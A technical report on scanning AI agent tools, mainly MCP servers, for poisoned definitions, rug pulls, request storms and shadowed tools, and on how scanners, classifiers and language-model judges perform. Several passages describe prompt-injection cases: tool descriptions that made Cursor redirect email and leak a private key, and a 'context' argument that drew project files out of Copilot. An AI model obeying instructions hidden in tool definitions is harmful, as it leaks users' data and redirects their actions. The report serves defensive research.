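# Security scanning of AI agent tools for tampered definitions, request storms and shadowed tools

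## Agent tools, their definitions and the three kinds of fault

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works towards a goal by taking actions as well as writing text. It acts through tools, which are functions that do things like search a database, send an email, read a file or run a command. The model normally receives a definition of each tool but not its code. The definition consists of a name, a description and an input schema (a formal list of the arguments that the tool accepts). Whoever runs the tool supplies its definition, and this may be a company or hobbyist the agent's user has never heard of.

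Security scanning of agent tools checks these definitions, and sometimes the code and traffic behind them, for faults. This report covers three kinds: tampered definitions, bursts of calls that overload a system, and tools that take the place of trusted ones or redirect their use. Most of the published work concerns the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024 as an open protocol that lets AI applications discover and call tools. Beretta, Carlock and Pease point out in *MCP Tools*, an article for the software company Elastic, that many of the same attacks also work on function calling and ChatGPT's plugins, which came before MCP.

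### From a list of tools to a call

MCP splits the work between two programs. An MCP server offers tools. An MCP client, which sits inside the AI application, fetches their definitions and sends the calls. The messages that pass between them appear in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a page of the current specification. For a user who asks about the weather in New York, the exchange runs as follows:

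1. The client sends the server a `tools/list` request, and the server returns its tool definitions.
2. The client passes the user's question to the model, together with the definitions from every server it has connected to.
3. The model picks the tool `get_weather` and writes the argument, "New York".
4. The client may ask the user to approve the call. The specification recommends that a person should always be able to refuse, but many users now accept calls without looking, as Beretta and colleagues observe.
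5. The client sends a `tools/call` request with the tool's name and the argument. The server runs the function and returns the result.
6. The client hands the result to the model, which writes an answer or picks another tool.

The definition behind this exchange can be very short. Here is a harmless one, adapted from the specification's own example:

```json
{
  "name": "get_weather",
  "description": "Report the current weather in one place",
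  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "location": { "type": "string", "description": "A town or postcode" }
    },
    "required": ["location"]
  }
}
```

The `name` is the identifier that the client sends back in step 5. The `description` is free text that the model uses to decide whether the tool suits the task. The `inputSchema` specifies, for the model and any software that checks the call, that the tool requires one text argument called `location`. That argument has its own description, so even this short definition has two places where its author can write anything. Software can check an argument against the schema and reject a number where text is required, but it has no comparable test for whether the descriptions match what the function does.

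The current revision of the specification is dated 28 July 2026 and replaces that of 25 November 2025. A roadmap last updated on 16 November 2026 schedules the next for 30 March 2027. The July revision removed sessions, and tool lists now come in a fixed order, with hints about how long a client may store them (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The lists also no longer vary from one connection to the next, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026). This helps scanners, because a scanner with the same credentials as the agent should now receive the same list. The list may still differ between callers with different permissions, and it may change over time. A dishonest server can also ignore the rule.

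### Why a description works as an instruction

The model receives the definitions and the user's request together, as text in its context (the text from which it produces its next output). Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues (2026) contrast this in *MCP-DPT* with ordinary links between programs, where the interface is usually fixed and a machine checks it. In MCP, before any tool has run, the names, descriptions and schemas influence which tool the model chooses and what arguments it writes.

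A tool's description is meant to steer the model. For example, the specification suggests that a shopping tool's description should mention when unused baskets expire, so that the model can take this into account before it creates one. An attacker can use the description to give the model hostile instructions. OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes lists of common software weaknesses, compares this to classic injection attacks, in which a program treats hostile data as commands. Here, the model treats hostile text written in plain language as commands.

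A tool can therefore do harm without running. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) describes an experiment with Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. The researchers connected it to a trusted server with a tool for sending email and to a malicious server with a tool for adding numbers. They had put instructions about email in the adding tool's description. When the user asked the agent to email a particular person, it sent the email to the attacker's address and did not mention the change. The adding tool did not have to run for the attack to work, because its description was already in the agent's context.

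Approval in step 4 gave little protection. In another experiment, in which the agent did call the adding tool, Cursor asked for confirmation but displayed a simplified version of the call. The user saw the sum but not the private login key that the agent had placed in a spare argument. Invariant Labs demonstrated both attacks on a single product and gave no success rate, so it is unclear how often they work.

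Argument names matter as well as descriptions. Beretta and colleagues warn that if an argument's name alone suggests that it should contain a summary of the working environment, a helpful model may fill in file contents or chat history unasked. A scan that checks descriptions but not schemas would miss this.

### Who can change a tool

A local server runs on the user's own machine, where it can execute commands and so put the whole machine at risk. A remote server runs on someone else's machine, and the main worry is the data the agent sends to it or fetches through it. Beretta and colleagues distinguish the two by the damage each can do, but where a server runs also affects who can alter a tool after a scan, which matters just as much.

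The operator of a remote server can change its code and definitions at any time without touching anything the user controls. With a local server, whoever publishes the software package or can write to the machine can make these changes. An organisation can keep a fixed copy of a local server and run only that. However, many launch commands request the latest version, so the publisher's changes can arrive the next time the server starts. The practice is common enough that Invariant Labs' *Introducing MCP-Scan* (2025), which announced a security scanner, gives readers such a command for starting the scanner.

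### The three faults

**Tampered definitions.** CrowdStrike's *How Agentic Tool Chain Attacks Threaten AI Agent Security* (2026) gives the example of a calculator tool that adds two numbers correctly, but whose description contains instructions for the model to read the user's private key first and pass it along in an extra argument. Placing instructions to the model inside a tool definition is called tool poisoning. A review of the calculator's code would find nothing wrong because the attack is in the description, which a scan of the definition would cover.

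The instructions may be there from the start, or the operator may add them after the user has approved the tool. A harmful change after approval is usually called a rug pull. Some rug pulls don't change the definition. In another of CrowdStrike's examples, a tool that fetches data works normally for weeks, until an attacker who controls the server adds a step that copies the data elsewhere. The name, description and schema could all stay the same, in which case only the code or the traffic would reveal the change.

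A **request storm** is a burst of tool calls large enough to overload a service or exhaust a budget. It can happen without an attacker. Suppose an agent is booking a journey and the booking tool rejects the date. The specification recommends that clients pass such errors to the model so that it can correct the argument and try again. One retry is sensible, but if the model misinterprets the error and nothing limits the attempts, the agent may keep retrying for hours, and the owner pays for every attempt.

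Each call in a request storm may be valid; the fault is the number of calls in a given time. A scanner can sometimes find text that would provoke repeated calls, but it cannot detect the burst itself, which shows only in traffic. The specification requires servers to limit the rate of calls. This protects the server but does less for the agent's owner, whose budget can still run out if the agent calls ten servers at once and stays below each server's limit.

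**Tool shadowing** has two meanings. In one, a tool takes a trusted tool's name. The specification calls for unique names only within a server, so two servers can each offer a tool called `search`, and clients that combine their tools need a way to tell them apart. Beretta and colleagues describe how an attacker could exploit this with a file reader that copies the name of a trusted one. The copy is described as more secure, but its code skips the check on which folders the agent may open.

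In the other, a definition changes how the model uses another server's tool, as in Invariant Labs' email experiment. CrowdStrike gives an office example in which a line in the description of a tool for calculating metrics makes the agent copy an outsider into every report it sends, without any change to the email tool, which the company had reviewed thoroughly.

Both kinds of shadowing leave evidence in the tool definitions. When two names clash, neither is wrong by itself, so a scan that reads one server at a time cannot find the clash. A description that redirects another tool is suspicious on its own. It is also a case of tool poisoning, so two scanners may file the same finding under different headings.

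OWASP uses "shadow server" for an MCP server that runs without an organisation's approval or supervision, such as one that a developer set up for a test with default passwords and then forgot. This is a separate problem from tool shadowing, because every tool on a shadow server may be legitimate, and a shadowing tool may be on a server that the security team approved. Finding shadow servers requires knowing which servers are running, which can't be learned from reading tool definitions.

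### The first scanner and the OWASP list

Invariant Labs, an AI agent security company, published its account of tool poisoning on 1 April 2025 and released MCP-Scan ten days later. The program located the configuration files in which AI applications record their servers, connected to those servers and retrieved their tool descriptions. It then checked the descriptions for hidden instructions, changes since an earlier scan and references to another server's tools. These checks covered tampered definitions and shadowed tools but not request storms, which cannot be detected from descriptions.

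The company that warned about the problem also sold products to protect against it, and recommended them in its advice to users. This is common in computer security and does not undermine the company's experiments, which it described in enough detail for others to repeat. However, the conflict of interest is a reason to want accuracy figures from another source.

Snyk (2025), a software security company, announced its purchase of Invariant Labs on 24 June 2025. The scanner later became Agent Scan, and Huszcza (2026) was using that name by 13 February 2026 in *Introducing Agent Scan*. Homebrew's catalogue entry for the *snyk-agent-scan* package still lists mcp-scan as the former name. The program now also examines skills, which are files of instructions that an agent loads for particular tasks. Part of the analysis takes place outside the user's machine, and Snyk receives the names and descriptions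 of the tools.

OWASP has drawn up an MCP Top 10, a list of the main risks in systems that use the protocol. Its entries are labelled 2025, but the list is still in beta release and pilot testing, the third of five phases, according to the project page. Tool poisoning is entry MCP03, and OWASP uses the term more broadly than above, to include compromised tools and their outputs as well as definitions. Shadow servers are MCP09. None of the ten titles mentions overload, so a team that used the list as its only checklist could easily leave out request storms. The closest entry is MCP08, on the lack of logs and monitoring, which would make a request storm hard for an organisation to notice.

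### Measuring a scanner's accuracy

A scanner can fail by missing a fault or by raising a false alarm, and a single percentage cannot describe both. Suppose that a scanner reads 1,000 tool definitions, of which 20 are faulty. The counts are invented:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Faulty | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Harmless | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of real faults that the scanner flags, here 16 of 20, or 80%. Precision is the share of alerts that are correct, here 16 of 65, or about 25%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the scanner flags, here 49 of 980, or 5%.

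People often confuse the last two. A false positive rate of 5% means that the scanner flags one in twenty harmless definitions, not that one in twenty alerts is wrong. In this example, three in four alerts are wrong because harmless definitions outnumber faulty ones by 49 to 1. Recall is also misleading on its own, since a scanner that flagged all 1,000 definitions would have perfect recall but a precision of 2%.

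Precision therefore depends on how common faults are among the items scanned. If *p* is the share of items that are faulty, *r* the recall and *f* the false positive rate, then

precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

With *r* at 80% and *f* at 5%, a *p* of 2% gives the precision of 25% above. On a test set in which half the definitions are faulty, the same scanner would have a precision of 94%. Anyone who bought it because of that result and ran it on a company's mostly harmless tools would get far more false alarms than they expected.

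## Listing the tools and choosing what the scan will read

A scan starts with an inventory of the tool surface, meaning all the tool definitions that an agent can see and the servers that supply them. If the scanner never finds a server, it cannot flag that server's definitions, and without an inventory nobody will notice the gap. Accuracy figures normally cover only the tools that the scanner has read, so they leave out the ones it missed.

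### Making the inventory

The inventory takes four steps:

1. Find the configuration files in which AI applications record their servers.
2. List every server in those files, with its launch command or web address.
3. Connect to each server and fetch its whole tool list. A server may send a long list in pages, each with a marker (a cursor) that the client sends back to get the next page. The list is complete only when a page arrives without a cursor.
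4. Record each tool with its server, the server's version, the time and the account that the scanner used.

The tool list can vary with the account and the time, so the record should include both. The list may also change without a new version number, because the public MCP registry, a catalogue of servers, does not version tool definitions. If a launch command specifies the latest version of a package, the record should give the version that actually ran.

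Finding the files can be difficult because one application may read its servers from several places. Snyk distinguishes an administrator's machine-wide settings, the user's own settings, project settings, and servers bundled with an extension. Version 0.6 of its Agent Scan checks every place where Cursor and VS Code keep their servers. For Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, it checks only the user's own settings, so it misses any server added by an administrator, a project or an extension. For two other agents, OpenClaw and Amp, it finds skills but no servers. Snyk publishes these gaps in a table, but a user who hasn't seen it could easily assume that a clean result covers everything.

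A search of laptops can also miss servers in projects that nobody has on their machine. APIsec, a security company, offers a tool that searches both source code repositories and the local machine for MCP configurations.

### What a scan can read

A scanner can draw on five kinds of information about a server:

| Input | What it reveals | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Launch commands, addresses, exposed passwords, unencrypted connections | The definitions that the server sends |
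| Live tool list | The names, descriptions and schemas that the model receives | What the code does; lists sent to other accounts or at other times |
| Source code | What the tools can do, including parts that no test run reaches | Whether the server runs this code; definitions built at start-up |
| Registry entry | Who claims to publish the server, and where to get it | Whether the claims are true; what the tools do |
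| Running behaviour | Files opened, connections attempted, data returned | Anything that the test run did not trigger |

A scan for tampered definitions needs the live list, because it contains the text the model will read. mcp-audit, a free scanner, reads only configuration files unless the user adds an option to connect to the servers. Its developer warns that a configuration can look clean while the server behind it sends poisoned descriptions. Configuration files are still worth reading for other faults, such as a package whose name is one letter away from a well-known server's. They also show whether connections are encrypted. This is relevant to the transport layer, one of the places where Rostamzadeh and colleagues found gaps in existing defences.

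Registry entries are weaker evidence. *MCP server security scores are review prompts, not verdicts* (Schipper, 2026) gives figures from MCP Observatory, a scanner that Schipper runs. On 6 September 2026 it listed 74,101 servers, of which 18,946 had a signal from the official registry. Schipper classes these signals as "reported" because they are claims relayed through the registry that nobody has independently confirmed.

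Running a server shows what it does, but only in response to the calls the scanner makes. *MCP-SandboxScan* (Tan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) compared the declared abilities of 33 server projects with their behaviour in a test run. In 19 projects, at least one tool appeared able to contact outside services, but only five of these projects showed signs of network activity in the run. The other 14 declared no such tool, yet four of them showed network activity. A scan that used only one kind of evidence would have missed some of the servers that can send data out.

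In *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities*, Huang, Huang and Milani Fard (2026) compared scanning source code with observing behaviour on nine deliberately vulnerable servers. The source code scan flagged both Python servers but none of the seven JavaScript servers, because it could not analyse JavaScript. Running the servers in a container produced alerts on all nine. However, five servers with faults as different as hostile instructions and outdated packages received the same risk score, 60.7 out of 100. The score may reflect something the servers had in common rather than their individual faults, but the test included no harmless server to check this.

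### Why the live list can differ from the code

Anyone who scans source code assumes that the server runs that code. Only the operator of a remote server can be sure of this. The publisher of a local server may have built its package from code that differs from the public repository. A build attestation, a signed record of how and from what source a package was built, helps rule this out. Schipper found 5,143 servers on npm or PyPI, the main package catalogues for JavaScript and Python, and 2,122 of them had an attestation. The remaining 68,958 servers in his index are repositories that users copy and run, with no signed record to check.

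Even the right code may not contain the definitions, because a program can assemble them when it starts, for example from a database or another web service's documentation. Tan and colleagues obtained live lists from 35 projects, and all 539 tools in them had descriptions. For another 36 projects, they had to extract the tools from the source code, and they recovered descriptions for only 377 of 588. The two groups contained different projects, so some of the missing descriptions may never have existed. Still, a scan for hidden instructions would have had no description to read for more than a third of the tools extracted from code.

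Even two clients with the same permissions may receive different lists from the same server. Start-up options on a local server can switch tools on or off, so two machines with the same package may have different tools. A dishonest operator could also recognise a scanner by its network address and send it a clean list, and nothing in the list would reveal this. The best precaution is to scan from the agent's machine with the agent's account, and to compare the result with the definitions that the agent's client received.

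A scanner may need login details before it can list a server's tools. mcp-audit's *Know what your AI agents are exposed to* cites a measurement of 7,973 live remote servers, of which 40.55% required no authentication and the rest required some.

### What four scanners read

Cisco's *MCP Scanner* accepts the widest range of inputs of the four scanners compared here. It finds the configuration files of well-known applications, fetches live tool lists from local and remote servers, and reads source code. It can also check a saved tool list without connecting to anything. For remote servers it accepts login tokens, so it can request the list that a signed-in agent would get. Cisco recommends scanning the source code for deeper analysis when it is available, and scanning the definitions when it is not.

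Agent Scan reads configuration files, live tool lists and skills. mcp-audit starts from configuration and has separate options for live lists and source code. Tencent's *A.I.G* (AI-Infra-Guard) includes an MCP scan that accepts a code repository's address or an uploaded archive. Because this scan does not need a running server, it is safer to use on unfamiliar code, but it cannot show what a remote operator is currently sending.

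| Scanner | Configuration | Live tool list | Server source code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snyk Agent Scan | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cisco MCP Scanner | Yes | Yes, or a saved copy | Yes, with a separate command |
| mcp-audit | Yes | With an option | With an option |
| Tencent A.I.G, MCP scan | No | No | Yes |

Two of these scanners can give different results for the same server because they read different things. A clean result from A.I.G and an alert from Agent Scan could both be correct if the code is harmless but the operator has changed the live definitions.

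### The risks of running a scan

A scanner usually has to start a local server to fetch its tool list, and starting the server runs its code. Snyk warns that Agent Scan executes the commands in the configuration files it scans. This is most dangerous when someone else wrote the files. Some applications keep a configuration file in the project's folder, so a developer who downloads a stranger's project and scans it could run a hostile command.

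Agent Scan shows the user each command and asks for permission before running it. This helps when the command is obviously strange, but an ordinary-looking command can start a malicious package. Snyk therefore recommends a sandbox, which restricts what a program can reach, for any configuration from an untrusted source.

Background scans run with no user to ask, so in version 0.6 they contact remote servers automatically but do not start local ones unless an administrator sets an option that Snyk labels dangerous. This is a sensible default, but an organisation that relies on background scans may have no live tool lists from its local servers.

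The scanner sends requests to remote servers, along with any login details in the configuration, but those servers do not run code on the scanner's machine. A hostile configuration could also point the scanner at an address inside the company's network. Agent Scan refuses to contact known addresses where cloud machines get their own credentials. It allows other internal addresses because companies run legitimate servers there.

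Some scanners also send definitions to an outside service. Agent Scan now sends server configurations and the contents of skills to Snyk, as well as tool names and descriptions. It removes secrets such as passwords first, but the description of an internal tool may still name a confidential project or a customer. Cisco's scanner can work with text patterns alone, which requires no outside service. Of its other two engines, one uses a language model and the other uses Cisco's online service. A plain scan with mcp-audit makes no network calls unless the user asks it to connect to a remote server.

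A scanner that uses a language model has a further weakness, because its model reads the same hostile text that the agent would. Tencent strengthened A.I.G's scanning agents against such text in May 2026. A.I.G also has no login system, and Tencent advises users not to put it on a public network.

### Starting servers in isolation

Tan and colleagues built a scanner, SandScope, that can run servers in two ways. If a tool is available in WebAssembly, a portable program format, SandScope gives it access only to selected files and settings and blocks the network by default. It runs other servers unmodified, as ordinary programs, without isolating them. Tan and colleagues recommend adding a sandbox such as a Docker container when these servers are untrusted.

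SandScope plants unique marker values in files, tool arguments and environment variables, which are settings that a program inherits from the machine and that often include passwords. It then starts the server, fetches the tool list, makes some calls and searches the responses for the markers. If a marker from an environment variable appears in a response, the server has put private data into text that the model would receive.

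SandScope flagged 16 of the 18 faulty programs in a purpose-built test set of 30, and none of the 12 harmless ones. The two it missed simulated contact with an attacker's server but left no trace in their output that SandScope could recognise.

Real servers were much harder to start. Tan and colleagues collected 100 popular MCP repositories from GitHub and attempted to run 91 of them:

| | Attempted | Completed | Build failed | Start-up failed | Call failed or timed out |
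|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Dedicated MCP servers | 42 | 28 (66.7%) | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| Related repositories | 49 | 7 (14.3%) | 15 | 21 | 6 |
| All | 91 | 35 (38.5%) | 19 | 31 | 6 |

The related repositories include examples, libraries and unfinished integrations, so the figure for dedicated servers is closer to what a user could expect. A company that scans its own servers should be able to start a larger share of them, because it already has working launch commands and login details. However, SandScope ran most of these servers unmodified, so the figures do not measure how often automatic start-up works in a strict sandbox. A server that needs the internet to start may fail if the sandbox blocks the connection.

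In a second pass, SandScope made more calls to the 35 servers that had worked. It ran 33 of them again and found markers in the answers of 12. Not all of these were security faults. One server had only repeated an invented argument in an error message, while another had returned the planted environment variable. To avoid doing damage, SandScope skipped tools whose names or descriptions suggested that they would delete, write, install or run something, so it left out many of the tools that could do the most harm.

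Containers can also fail to isolate a server from the host machine. Agent Security Index's *MCP gateways & scanners* (2026) lists a serious flaw in Docker's MCP Gateway, which runs servers in containers. A malicious label on a container image could make the gateway run code on the host, until version 0.42.2 fixed the flaw. The scanner that Huang and colleagues tested needs a privileged container for its monitoring, and such a container has far more access to the host than an ordinary one. A disposable virtual machine with no real credentials would be a safer place to run such a scan on hostile servers.

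### Fault found, nothing found, not examined

A scan produces no findings about the tools of a server that fails to start or that the user declines to run. If a report can only record "fault" or "no fault", it will list these servers with the harmless ones.

Schipper's index shows how often this could happen. MCP Observatory had read the source code of 66,212 of its 74,101 servers. Of the 7,889 unread servers, 1,944 would have received an A or a B, the grades that Schipper considers reassuring, but the site labels them "insufficient evidence". Another 101 unread servers had a poor grade, which the site keeps as a minimum level of concern because reading the code could only lower the grade.

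Schipper adds that every other dashboard he has seen displays "nothing found" and "never looked" in the same green. He has a stake in this comparison because his own product distinguishes the two. But the same confusion appears in Huang and colleagues' results, where the seven JavaScript servers that their source code scan could not analyse each received a risk score of 0.0, although all seven were deliberately vulnerable.

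A report therefore needs a third outcome, "not examined", and it needs one for each input. MCP Observatory had captured the tools of only 33,222 servers, so there were at least 32,990 whose source code it had read but whose tools it had not captured. A single label for the whole server would hide this. In the following example, which is invented, each cell has its own outcome and a reason for anything that the scanner did not examine:

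| Server | Configuration | Live tool list | Source code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | Nothing found | Fault found | Nothing found |
| File reader | Nothing found | Not examined: user declined | Nothing found |
| Invoices | Fault found | Not examined: login failed | Not examined: code not public |

Slow servers can end up in the third group too. Agent Scan and mcp-audit both wait ten seconds for a server by default. In Tan and colleagues' study, half the successful scans finished within 3.2 seconds, but one in twenty took more than 24.2 seconds, mostly because of slow builds and start-ups. If a server does not respond in time, mcp-audit records an error in its report.

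The distinction matters most when software acts on the result without a person reading it. mcp-audit exits with code 0 for a clean scan, 1 for findings and 2 for errors, so a build system can stop on an incomplete scan and report the reason. Agent Scan's mode for automated builds signals failure both for findings and for servers it could not examine. A team can set it to ignore particular kinds of failure, but a build could then pass with a server the scanner never examined.

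## Checking tool definitions for hidden instructions

Once a scanner has a server's tool list, it can check the text for instructions that an attacker has hidden there. A thorough check runs from the cheapest method to the most expensive:

1. Collect every piece of text in the definition.
2. Flag characters that a reader cannot see.
3. Compare the text with rules for suspicious wording.
4. Pass the text to a trained classifier, a language model or both.
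5. Give the result to a person.

The usual ways of verifying software do not help much in finding hidden instructions in tool definitions. *MCPGuard* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out that users can check ordinary programs against signatures and fingerprints, but MCP has no way to verify where a tool's text came from or whether it is safe. Even a signature would only show who wrote a description and that nobody had altered it since, so a person or program would still have to judge what the text means.

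### Collecting the text

The tool's main description is the obvious place to look, but *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, also lists instructions in the descriptions of arguments. The scanner therefore has to go through the whole definition, including every level of the schema, and record where it found each piece of text. The short weather tool from the first section yields four pieces:

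| Place in the definition | Text |
|---|---|
| Tool name | `get_weather` |
| Tool description | Report the current weather in one place |
| Argument name | `location` |
| Argument description | A town or postcode |

Larger schemas can also contain titles, default values, examples and lists of permitted values. Clients differ in which of these they pass to the model, so a scanner should collect them all. Servers can also supply ready-made prompts and documents, which a scan of only the tool list would miss. Rostamzadeh and colleagues include these in the material that enters the model's context.

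Beretta and colleagues show how much information an attacker can get through one argument. They wrote a tool for formatting Python code, gave it an extra argument called `context`, and used the description to request the whole conversation in that argument. When they tested the tool with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, the model filled the argument with the project's folder structure, a file's contents, and a list of the other tools it could use. The name `context` looks harmless without the description, so a reviewer needs to see the two together.

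Collecting text costs almost nothing. If the scanner's developers forget a field, however, none of the later steps can find an instruction in it.

### Characters that a reader cannot see

Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to each character, includes some characters that are invisible or change how the text around them appears. *MCP-38* names three kinds of characters that attackers use: zero-width spaces, which are invisible; direction marks, which can change the order of displayed text; and look-alike letters from other alphabets, such as a Cyrillic "а" in place of a Latin "a". According to Beretta and colleagues, models can still read instructions written in invisible characters. A user who inspects the tool's description before approving it will not see these instructions.

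The scanner finds these characters by looking up the category of every character and flagging any that print nothing or control text direction. It can also check for look-alike letters by flagging words that mix alphabets. This takes a single pass through the text and needs no outside service.

Scanning for invisible characters is likely to cause false alarms in some languages because these characters have legitimate uses. Persian spelling uses a zero-width character between certain letters, many emoji contain a similar one, and Arabic and Hebrew text may need direction marks. A long run of invisible characters in an English description of a calculator is therefore much more suspicious than a single one in a Persian description.

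A scanner should remove invisible characters from its working copy of a tool definition before it applies any rules, since one in the middle of a word can prevent a match. It should keep the original text as evidence.

Encoded text can pass this check because all of its characters are visible. Base64, for example, is a standard way to write data as letters, digits and a few symbols. A person cannot read it at a glance, but a model can often decode it and follow the instructions inside. The scanner can decode any long string of this kind and check the result like other text.

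### Pattern rules

A pattern rule describes wording that often appears in attacks, and the scanner reports any text that matches. Many scanners write their rules in YARA, a language that malware analysts use. The rules run quickly. *MCP-Guard* (Xing, Qi and colleagues, 2025) measured an average of 1.8 milliseconds per item for its set. A person can read a rule and see why it matched.

The trouble is that honest developers use many of the same words. Cankurt (2026), in *MCP Server Security Audit 2026*, tested this on real tools in April 2026. Cankurt, who runs a website that reviews security products, scanned 33 local servers with the pattern rules in Cisco's scanner. The servers had 433 tools, and the scanner raised 27 alerts about ten of the servers. Cankurt then compared each alert with the tool's actual description:

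| Cankurt's conclusion | Alerts |
|---|---:|
| Ordinary instructions about which tool to call first | 8 |
| Functions that the tool openly offers | 10 |
| Other mistaken matches | 3 |
| Genuine concerns | 6 |
| Total | 27 |

The first group contains all eight alerts for prompt injection, which is hostile text that a model treats as instructions. The rule Cankurt prints for them matches "you" or "user", followed by a word such as "must" or "should", a verb such as "call" or "use", and "this tool" or "this function". One of the matches was in context7, a popular server that looks up software documentation. The description of its first tool includes an instruction that begins "You MUST call this function", because that tool finds the identifier the second tool needs, and a good description should explain this.

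The same sentence could be part of an attack if it made the agent call a stranger's tool before every task. A rule that matches only the wording cannot distinguish these cases, because they differ in what the tool does and which other tools it affects.

Another rule matches script tags, which mark program code inside a web page. It flagged a browser tool whose description says it removes script tags from the pages it returns. A third rule, meant to find tools that leak personal data, matched the word "name" in the description of a project management tool, where it referred to the project's name. The rule as Cankurt prints it is so simple that it would probably have flagged far more of the 433 tools, so the scanner's version may have further conditions.

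Cankurt reports a "false positive rate" of about 78%, but this is the share of alerts that were false (21 of 27), so the precision was about 22%. The 21 false alerts concerned at most 21 of the nearly 430 harmless tools, so the actual false positive rate was no more than about 5%. This assumes that the tools without alerts were harmless, since Cankurt reviewed only the alerts. A false positive rate of 78% would mean the scanner had flagged more than 330 of the 433 tools.

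One person made all these judgements, and at least one is inconsistent. Cankurt calls an alert about a PostgreSQL database tool, `pg_manage_query`, a false positive in one part of the audit but includes it among the six genuine concerns in another. The count of six is therefore uncertain, although treating this alert as false would raise the share of false alerts only slightly, to 22 of 27 (81%).

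All six concerned tools with risky but openly described abilities, such as searching a user's files, where login keys may be stored, or running any command on a database. None was a hidden instruction. These warnings are useful, but none of the scan's 27 alerts for tool poisoning was confirmed. The audit can't measure the rules' recall because it included no known poisoned tools. It also tested only one of the three engines in Cisco's scanner.

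Severity labels did not help sort the alerts. The scanner rated 25 of the 27 as high because its labels describe how much damage that type of attack could do, whether or not the match is a real attack.

### Trained classifiers

A classifier learns from examples that people have labelled as hostile or harmless, so nobody has to write down the suspicious wording in advance. It typically works in three steps:

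1. It converts the text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, in which texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.
2. From these numbers it calculates a score between 0 and 1, which estimates the probability that the text is hostile.
3. The scanner flags the text if the score is above a chosen threshold.

Xing and colleagues trained MCP-Guard's classifier by adjusting its calculation to reduce a penalty for wrong scores. The penalty is −log(*s*) for a hostile text with score *s* and −log(1 − *s*) for a harmless one, so it is largest when the classifier is confident but wrong. With natural logarithms, a hostile text that scores 0.9 adds a penalty of 0.11, while one that scores 0.1 adds 2.30.

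The threshold is a choice for whoever runs the scanner. A lower one catches more attacks but also flags more harmless text.

*Machine Learning-Based Detection of MCP Attacks* (2026) reports that trained classifiers outperformed YARA rules on tool descriptions. Two that did particularly well were BERT, an older language model often used for sorting text, and a support vector classifier, which looks for the boundary that best separates two groups of examples. No single feature reliably showed that a description was hostile. That depended on context, as it did in Cankurt's examples. Rules still catch obvious attacks almost instantly, and every match can be explained, whereas a classifier gives only a score, so the study's description of YARA rules as "largely obsolete" seems too strong.

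Most of the effort goes into collecting and labelling the examples, and repeating this as attacks change. Running a classifier takes little compute. Docs.rs' *jailguard 0.1.2* (2026), the documentation of a small open-source classifier, lists an embedding time of about 13 milliseconds on a recent Apple processor and 36 on an older Intel one.

The same documentation shows how a classifier can fail. On 7,049 texts from the same sources as its training data, jailguard was right 98.4% of the time. On 147 texts from a set of "hard negatives" (harmless texts that resemble attacks), its accuracy fell to 89.1% and its precision to 76.6%. These percentages imply that the set contained 106 harmless texts and that jailguard flagged 11 of them, or about 10%, compared with about 1% in the first test. It did very well on another unfamiliar set of 5,000 texts, so resemblance to attacks seems to cause more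 errors than unfamiliarity alone. The sample is small and the figures are the developer's own. Still, tool descriptions are full of firm instructions to a model, so many harmless ones are likely to resemble attacks.

### Language models

The scanner can also use a general language model to check whether a definition looks hostile. Beretta and colleagues demonstrated this with a short prompt that listed signs of malicious activity, such as data theft, added web addresses, commands with raised permissions and encoded text. The model had to return each tool's name, a 0 or a 1, and a reason for any 1.

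The model passed a simple addition tool and flagged the Python formatter because it requested the full conversation. It also flagged a database tool whose description contained commands for the agent to ignore its earlier instructions and write every answer as a rhyme. The rhyme was harmless, but a similar override could be used to give a worse instruction, so the alert was reasonable. The model's written reason, unlike a score alone, lets a reviewer see this immediately. Beretta and colleagues tested the prompt on examples they had written themselves, gave no error rates, and warned that it was not ready for real use.

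Results depend heavily on the model. Xing and colleagues had eight language models judge the same test set on their own. GPT-4o-mini found 97.0% of the attacks, while TinyLlama, a much smaller model, found 13.7%. Gemma 7B found 90.7%, but only 39.8% of its alerts were correct. Attacks made up 41% of the test set, so flagging everything would have given slightly better precision.

Language models are also slow and relatively expensive. GPT-4o-mini took an average of 788 milliseconds per item and DeepSeek's chat model almost 3.4 seconds. This hardly matters for a weekly scan of a few hundred definitions, but it does for a check that runs before every call. Hostile text can also influence the model judging it.

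Paraphrased text, or text spread over several tools, can pass a check that reads each tool alone.

A language model can also replace a description instead of judging it. *TRUSTDESC* (2026) presents a system that ignores the supplied description and writes a new one from the tool's code. It selects the code that the tool can reach, generates a description, and runs the tool to verify the description. According to *TRUSTDESC*, this reduced poisoning, improved the agent's choice of tools, and remained effective against attackers who adapted to it. The method needs the source code, so it is of little use for a remote server whose operator keeps the code private.

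### MCP-Guard's three stages

MCP-Guard, which is unrelated to Wang and colleagues' similarly named work, combines pattern matching, a classifier and a language model. It runs between the AI application and the server and inspects tool calls at runtime. The same methods can also be applied to tool definitions, and the training data include attacks placed in descriptions and schemas.

MCP-Guard's first stage has pattern rules for dangerous system commands, database attacks, private file locations, suspicious tags and references to fake calls or outside servers. If a rule matches, MCP-Guard blocks the item immediately.

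In the second stage, everything else goes to a classifier, a version of the published embedding model Multilingual E5 that Xing and colleagues retrained on labelled attacks. This fine-tuning raised the model's accuracy from 65.4% to 96.0%. MCP-Guard blocks items with high scores and passes those with low ones.

In the **third stage**, a language model judges items that the classifier scored between 0.45 and 0.55. It must answer "safe", "unsafe" or "uncertain", and it does not see the classifier's score. MCP-Guard lets the item through if the answer is "safe" and blocks it if the answer is "unsafe". If the answer is "uncertain", MCP-Guard blocks the item if the classifier's score is above a threshold. Xing and colleagues suggest a threshold of 0.45.

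With these settings, "uncertain" always leads to a block, because only items that score above 0.45 reach the arbiter. All of these items would have been blocked without it, so the arbiter can only reduce the number of blocks.

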